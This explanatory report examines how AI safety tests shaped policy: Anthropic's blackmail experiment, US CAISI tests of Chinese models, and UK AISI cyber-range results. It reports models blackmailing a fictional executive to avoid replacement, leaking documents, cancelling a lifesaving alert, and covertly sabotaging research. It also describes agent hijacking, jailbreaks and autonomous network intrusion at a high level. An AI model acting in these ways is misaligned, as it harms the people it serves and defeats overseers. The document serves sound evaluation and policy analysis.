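In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so access to compromising information was not enough to produce blackmail. The high rates for other developers' models are more informative than the rate for Opus 4, because the researchers had not adjusted the story to get a reaction from those models.

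The blackmail rates depended heavily on the story. Without the conflicting goal, the median rate fell from 79% to about 32%, and GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. Adding a direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate in the main version from 96% to 37%. A hundred runs are enough to put Opus 4's rate in the main version, without that instruction, between about 90% and 98%. But all hundred runs repeated the same situation, so they are little help in predicting what the model would do in other situations.

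In another of Anthropic's scenarios, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time when their goal conflicted with the company's, even though nobody was threatening to replace them. In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to emergency services. Seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

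The models may also have recognised the story as a test. The researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Their percentages imply that it called the situation real in 107 of 500 runs and blackmailed in 59 of those (55%). It called the situation a test in 324 runs and blackmailed in 21 (6.5%). Anthropic suggested that artificial tests might therefore understate the problem. That is possible, but the company acknowledged that a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The runs in which the model called the situation real may also have differed in other ways.

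Anthropic acknowledged the experiment's main limitations. It had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real work usually offers other options. The prompts also put the important facts close together, which might have encouraged the models to use all of them. Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common.

### A result chosen to be "visceral"

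A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. The team wanted "results that are visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The programmer Willison (2026) published the quotation on his blog in March. The 2025 report gave another aim, finding problems early enough to fix them. The two aims are compatible, and the quotation is one team member's account.

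The result can be true even if Anthropic wanted to impress policymakers. The company published its code, so doubters can run the test themselves. The demonstration also made Anthropic's own product look bad, since Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate.

The experiment's purpose matters more for what the researchers chose to show. A team looking for something visceral will prefer blackmail to duller failures that may be more common, such as an assistant wrongly reporting that it has finished a task. So the experiment is a poor guide to which failures officials should expect most often.

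Some decisions require knowing only that a behaviour is possible. Anthropic recommended that a person approve any action an AI agent can't undo, and that organisations consider how much information an agent needs. A government department could adopt both easy precautions based on this experiment, but a law based on the assumption that AI agents often blackmail people would need evidence from real use, or at least from much more realistic tests.

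### How the finding changed in the retelling

News coverage often left out the experiment's conditions, especially in headlines. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, omitted the fictional setting, though the summary below it mentioned a "fictional test". VentureBeat's headline gave the blackmail rate of up to 96%, and its article explained that the companies were simulated. A month after Nolan's article, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways.

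In the experiment, most of the models blackmailed a fictional executive in a story written to leave them no other way to protect their goal, and none did so without a threat or a conflict. A reader who sees only "96%" could easily mistake it for the share of AI assistants that would blackmail their employers.

Anthropic's staff could also make the results sound more general than they were. In February 2026 a video clip spread in which the company's UK policy chief, speaking at the Sydney Dialogue conference, agreed with the host that the model had been "ready to kill someone". That phrase leaves out that the scenario was fictional and relied on an improbable chain of events to put the executive in the server room.

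Statements by ministers and legislators about the experiment are much harder to find than news stories about it, and there is little public evidence that the experiment changed a bill or a government decision. Members of Congress became alarmed about AI in September 2026, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) attributes their alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity.

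Alarm about AI also provoked a backlash. In October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling him not to be alarmist. Moreno thought the company's plan to sell shares to the public contradicted its warnings that its technology might lead to human extinction, according to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a report by 李 on a Chinese financial news site. The letter concerned Anthropic's warnings in general, but any frightening demonstration by a company with something to sell can raise the same suspicion.

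### The comparison with ape-language research

A month after Anthropic's full report, twelve researchers at Britain's AISI criticised this line of work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

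Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI studies, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that credits models with human intentions. They argued that the blackmail scenario encouraged the behaviour that the researchers then reported, so it revealed little about how often models would do such things elsewhere. They compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone offstage. They wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

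Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail experiment better than others. Anthropic included a control version and reported rates as well as anecdotes. But the control shows only that a threat or a conflict mattered, not whether models would still blackmail someone if they had a reasonable alternative, such as asking an available manager.

An outside critic rewrote the replacement-only story to make it more realistic. In 30 runs, ten of which left out the affair, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed once but tried to undermine its replacement about half the time. The results changed greatly when the critic removed or altered a line telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals.

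Defenders of the experiment reply that it was an existence proof. Anthropic had trained its models not to do things like this, and one genuine case shows that the training didn't always work. The contrived setting doesn't undermine that claim, because a well-trained model should refuse to blackmail people in strange situations too. The experiment also wasn't a jailbreak, since no user was trying to talk the model into blackmail.

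The actor comparison is also weaker than it first seems, because an AI agent, unlike an actor, might have access to someone's real email, and a threat it sent while playing a role would reach a real person. Anthropic's later research does suggest that role-play was part of the explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 models treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned from other texts about how an AI would behave in one. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

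The critics were therefore probably right about much of the cause, and Anthropic was right that the behaviour was a fault worth fixing. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. This finding is more useful to a regulator than the blackmail rate because it suggests asking developers whether their safety training covers the kind of work their models now do.

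### Whether demonstrations change minds

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks human extinction from advanced AI is a serious risk, has argued that demonstrations will fail to persuade many informed sceptics. When a model does something bad, a knowledgeable sceptic can examine its code, training and instructions and conclude that it was obviously going to behave that way. The behaviour will often seem obvious in hindsight even to sceptics who couldn't have predicted it, and sceptics who aren't surprised see no reason to change their minds.

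The blackmail result can look obvious in hindsight, because the researchers gave a model a goal, a deadline and a secret it could use. But few people who call it obvious would have guessed beforehand that GPT-4.1 would blackmail in 80% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Researchers could test this by asking sceptics to predict the results before a demonstration. One sceptic who replied to Byrnes accepted his description as fair and named results that would change their mind.

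Byrnes's own answer is that people reject the case for extinction risk for different reasons, and a demonstration addresses only some of them. Someone who assumes AI systems do only what their users intend may learn something from it. It won't persuade someone who expects companies or governments to step in before anything serious happens, because that is a belief about people and institutions. Byrnes suggested telling experts who aren't surprised by the demonstration that it is meant for other people, and ideally quoting real people whose claims it disproves.

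Many ministers and legislators could learn something from a demonstration, since they have little reason to know how models behave under pressure. But they are also less able than an expert to notice what a scenario leaves out, so a demonstration may persuade them of more than it proves. If they later learn how contrived it was, they may discount the next warning as well. Another objection in the discussion of Byrnes's argument was that rewarding people for raising alarm encourages false alarms as much as true ones. Publishing the conditions and control results next to the dramatic example reduces both problems, though busy officials may not read them.

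The claim that visceral results persuade policymakers is plausible, but no published experiment or survey appears to have measured whether demonstrations like this change officials' views. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to watch the demonstration or read a plain summary of the results, then ask both groups how common they think the behaviour is and what they would do about it.

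### The same test in 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was considered solved, and quoted Anthropic blaming the behavior on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". But Anthropic also wrote that aligning highly intelligent models remained an unsolved problem, and that its checks could not yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

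A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios resembling the test made it misbehave less on the test but not on a broader set of checks. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model without this training. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiment.

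More general training worked better. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. This improved its test results as much as training on a far larger set of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better on the broader checks.

Anthropic's perfect scores cover only its own models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the original study with newer models from six developers, but used new fictional scenarios. One of the five authors works at AISI, which had published the ape-language critique. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it had objected to. The other 11 models together intervened covertly in one of 220 runs. In another scenario, many models altered company records in ways that helped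 a user hide possible fraud.

In the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues reported their numbers more carefully. They gave margins of error and warned that 20 runs could be enough to show that a behaviour recurs but were too few to rank the models. Gemini acted covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, for which a 95% interval would be about 34% to 74%. They also explained that they had searched for failures and adjusted scenarios to particular models, so a low rate might mean only that they had not found a scenario that produced the behaviour in that model.

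By then Lynch and colleagues could also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to try to make him reverse the decision. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no script steering them towards the break-in either.

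## US government tests of Chinese AI models

In September 2025 the US government published its first full comparison of American AI models with those of a Chinese developer, and it has since tested several more Chinese models. A government testing a rival country's products has an interest in finding faults, unlike Anthropic, which ran its blackmail experiment partly on its own products and was embarrassed by the results.

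R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, raised fears in January 2025 that China was catching up in AI and briefly sent US stock markets down, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI has a declared stake in the competition with China, because its duties include ensuring US "dominance" of international AI standards.

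### What CAISI measured

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance.

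In December 2025 CAISI published scores for eight performance benchmarks next to those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Here they are for DeepSeek's best model and for the top scorer among GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5% | 40.0% | 33.5 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 66.7% | 36.7% | 30.0 |
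| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 66.7% | 54.8% | 11.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9% | 77.6% | 14.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8% | 86.2% | 5.6 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9% | 79.3% | 7.6 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, several languages | 87.7% | 82.2% | 5.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 90.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 |

The hacking gap is too large to be explained by most doubts about the tests. Cybench has only 40 tasks, each a "capture-the-flag" exercise in which the model succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text. If each score came from one attempt per task, the margin of error on the gap would be about 20 points either way, and DeepSeek would still be well behind. CAISI also found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a Cybench answer online, which would account for at most 7.5 points. By the same rough margin-of-error estimate, the 14-point gap on OTIS-AIME, which has 30 problems, could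 be due to chance.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. That test had 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

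### What the Commerce Department announced

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the risk more strongly than his department's testers did. The testers wrote that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, and they described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas tested, Daily Security Review reported. Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

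| What the announcement promoted | What CAISI had measured | What the announcement left out |
|---|---|---|
| "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | The best US model won on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software and hacking | How small some other gaps were, and that DeepSeek had just released a newer model |
| DeepSeek costs more than comparable US models | One US model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance | That the comparison used the developers' listed prices |
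| DeepSeek is far easier to hijack | A ratio of 12 to 1 | The rates behind the ratio |
| DeepSeek is far easier to jailbreak | 94% against 8% | That CAISI had tested downloaded copies, and whether the answers were useful |
| DeepSeek advances Communist Party narratives | A ratio of 4 to 1 | The rates behind the ratio |
| Relying on foreign AI is dangerous | Three models from one Chinese company | Every other foreign developer |

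A ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would treat those very differently.

The cost finding went out of date almost immediately. DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week, too late for the evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. An article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, put DeepSeek's recent price cuts at more than 50%. The cheaper American model in the evaluation was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). If V3.1 had cost half as much for the same work, it would have been about 23% cheaper than GPT-5 mini instead of more expensive.

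### Which models to compare

The "best US model" varied by benchmark, so DeepSeek was being compared with the top scores of several models. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests above and gpt-oss on six, all except the two hacking tests. The comparison with gpt-oss matters most to a company that wants to run a model on its own servers, because gpt-oss was the only American model in the evaluation with open weights. Such a company could reasonably have taken the same results as a reason to choose DeepSeek, at least if it didn't need the model to resist hijacking.

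CAISI explained its choices more fully in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the cost comparison, it excluded US models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or charged significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is sensible for comparing similar models, but it also removes every expensive US model, which should favor the US in the comparison. DeepSeek was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI reported this in its key findings.

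CAISI also fixed its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, whereas it read DeepSeek's published scores as implying a lag of about two months. But DeepSeek had itself conceded a lag of three to six months, according to CFR, so the two sides disagreed less than CAISI's comparison suggested.

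### Downloaded models and protected services

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) noted that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service. CAISI tested the closed American models through their developers' services, which can add filters. Some of the difference in jailbreaking could therefore come from the filters rather than the models.

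CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, explains that CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models to match what a customer would get by running them independently. CAISI warned that tests of the developers' online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Testing a copy on CAISI's own servers is the right test for an American firm that plans to download a Chinese model and add no filters of its own. It is much less informative about DeepSeek's app, which most government employees would be likely to use. The main worry about the app is where users' data goes, and nobody can learn that from a copy on CAISI's servers. The choice between testing the app and testing a download matters less for political content. A study described in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found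 that R1's censorship is in the weights themselves, so it comes with the download. The language used has a larger effect on political content. In CAISI's December tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

When CAISI measures capability, it has the American developers' outer filters switched off. The public can't use the American models in that form, though anyone can use the Chinese models as CAISI tests them. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap in hacking ability is therefore smaller than the published one.

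### Whether compliance is dangerous

The 94% figure measures how often the model responded. CAISI's announcement didn't report whether the answers were accurate. It also didn't compare them with what someone could find without the model, a comparison the better biology studies had made.

By July 2026 CAISI had partly addressed this problem by scoring how much relevant detail GLM-5.2's answers contained, as well as whether the model complied. It found that jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But its biology test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure. Its test of malicious hacking requests had only 30 questions.

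The hacking results are more worrying where CAISI measured compliance and ability on the same tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. On the full set of 41 such tasks, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Testers can run and check even a partial exploit, so these results are much better evidence of danger than a willingness to talk about hacking.

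Refusal rates also matter less for open models because anyone with a copy can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The risk from a determined attacker depends mostly on what the model can do, and the jailbreak rate matters mainly to firms that offer the model to customers.

### The 2026 tests

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models. CAISI still published two in July, both on Chinese models. If the instruction remains in force for American models, the public will get regular official reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models only.

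The July reports also included some favorable results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, less than a year after CAISI had made hijacking one of its main warnings about DeepSeek. But GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than closed American models when CAISI used software to search for new attacks.

CAISI tested the next model jointly with Britain's AISI, which gives some protection against national bias. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which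 lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

### How many months behind

Both institutes express the gap in months, which is easy for officials to remember but doesn't show several choices behind the estimate. CAISI starts with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the scores that best fit the results and rescales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

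DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI estimated the lag by finding an American model about as good as V4 Pro, which was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

Britain's AISI looks directly for an earlier closed model with similar results. Its range of four to seven months comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. Set side by side, using release dates where an institute named only the matching model, the estimates are closer than the headline figures suggest:

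| Model | Tasks | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | 8 months | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | No separate estimate | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | Not tested | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects combined | 6 months | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |

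Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the remaining difference between the institutes comes from the subjects they tested. On AISI's simulated networks, V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time at hacking. V4 Pro's lag on these networks therefore falls outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

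Other estimates of the lag are similar. The research group Lyptus put the lag in hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a general lag of four to eight months. The gap can disappear on narrower tasks. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Mythos at finding software flaws, though it was far worse at exploiting them in CAISI's tests.

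AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shortened. It warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

In August Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, judged its next model so capable at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote in November that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence was an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That gap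 was within the range AISI had published in July. The new claim was that the jump AISI had been unsure about had reached open models too, and it came from a competitor. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had found only that Z.ai's model was the best open one at hacking.

A model that lags behind others can still be dangerous. The committees cited public reports that the attackers who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026 had used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

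### Decisions before and after the tests

Most of the US government's restrictions on DeepSeek came before CAISI evaluated its models. NASA and the US Navy had told staff not to use DeepSeek by early 2025, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, months before the evaluation. Members of Congress were already trying to ban DeepSeek from government devices when CAISI published its results, and Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped they would win the bill more support from both parties. He could cite the results as a reason for the ban, but CAISI had tested downloaded models, while much of the case for the bill concerned the company's access to data.

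Export controls also came before published tests. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, a year and a half before CAISI published a test of one of the company's models.

Some later measures rest on different evidence. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, jointly advised American AI developers on how to stop Chinese firms from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over it in July. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times (2026) that Bessent's remarks reflected anxiety about China's progress. Benchmark scores can't settle whether a developer used distillation, because a model may score well either way.

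The clearest use of the tests came later, in the House committees' report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, which the chairmen, both Republicans, released on 20 November 2026. They had opened their investigation in April, so the July and September findings strengthened a case they were already making. They recommended that companies find out which models they are running, and that the United States build an alternative, because it had no open model that could compete on price and performance. Fourteen months earlier, Lutnick had announced American dominance based on an evaluation in which DeepSeek outscored the American open model on most of the published tests.

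In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argued for a policy between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. To support such a policy, CAISI would need to compare Chinese and American open models on the same servers with the same added filters, because American companies choose between the models under those conditions.

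## British government tests of AI cyber-attacks, April to December 2026

Britain's tests of AI hacking in 2026 informed government advice more directly than CAISI's tests of Chinese models, which mostly added support for policies that American officials already favoured. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network it had ever simulated. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, told them to reassess their risks. In April, by contrast, American officials warned bank chiefs about a new Anthropic model before AISI had published any results on it.

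### From hacking exercises to simulated networks

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has kept building harder tests as the models improved. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty, the easiest for technical people who aren't hackers and the hardest for experts.

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to mark and repeat, but each tests a single skill. Someone attacking a company has to get from machine to machine, often through dozens of steps, and recover when a step fails. AISI tests for this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so AISI could count the steps a model completed as well as check whether it reached the end.

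RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggested that capture-the-flag tasks may be nearing saturation, when the best models all score too highly to be told apart. RAND thought that ranges without defenders might soon become saturated too, and recommended tests with active defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

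The range results attracted more attention. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

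AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher one. The score of 3 in 10 therefore partly reflects the limit AISI chose.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

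Neither range had anyone defending it, and the tests did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Its conclusion was unusually careful because it specified the kind of target, the access the model started with and the question left open.

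In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which made it the first model to complete both.

### Zero Energy

By summer, The Last Ones was becoming less useful for measuring the best models. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with real defences. The hardest of these was Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

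AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the network's security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines.

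The most important change was that AISI planted no route for the models to find. Earlier ranges each contained a path that the builders knew about, whereas experts had tried to remove such paths from Zero Energy, so a model would have to find something they had missed. AISI gave the models no login details and told them only to take administrative control of the research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Zorz gives the typical time and cost of a successful run:

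| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

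#### The conditions

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its abstract warns that these results don't reflect performance in public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives some idea of the difference. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore harder to misuse through OpenAI's service than Sol, even though it can break into Zero Energy and Sol can't. The Zero Energy result doesn't show whether Astra would be more or less useful than Sol to an ordinary criminal with a public account.

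The network's automated protection could block some actions, but it had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The test therefore did not show whether the models could avoid detection for 15 hours or keep their access once somebody was looking for them.

AISI also misconfigured a router on the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a company's network, but not of whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

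The mistake does not explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, assuming that Sol started from the same position. It makes the test a little more realistic, because real networks contain configuration mistakes that their owners haven't noticed. But it complicates the claim that there was no planted route, because AISI had accidentally left a way in.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be at some companies. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. Internet access was off throughout, a sensible precaution after agents in an earlier AISI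 test had acted against real people and organisations online, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve their performance. The description is correct for the models' ability under these test conditions, but they could perform worse against a company with its own security team.

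#### The "Critical" threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached this threshold, and AISI considered that Zero Energy supported the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

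The support depends on what counts as "hardened". The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The same model compromised AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two testers used different targets and may have given the model different amounts of time, so the results don't contradict each other. But if a threshold uses "hardened" without defining it, two competent testers could reach different conclusions about whether a model meets it.

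According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November.

### What ten or twelve attempts can show

A run on a cyber range can take many hours and tens of millions of tokens, so AISI makes only a few attempts per model. The results are correspondingly uncertain. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂. For n attempts and 95% confidence, the condition is:

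|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, a true rate of 60% is 30 points from the observed 30%. The formula allows a gap of up to 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 30.4 points, so 60% just meets the condition, but 61% doesn't. If all n attempts succeed, the condition simplifies to p ≥ n/(n + 3.84), so for 12 out of 12 the lowest true rate that meets it is 12/15.84, or 76%.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
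|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure, its interval would be about 65–99%, which would make little practical difference.

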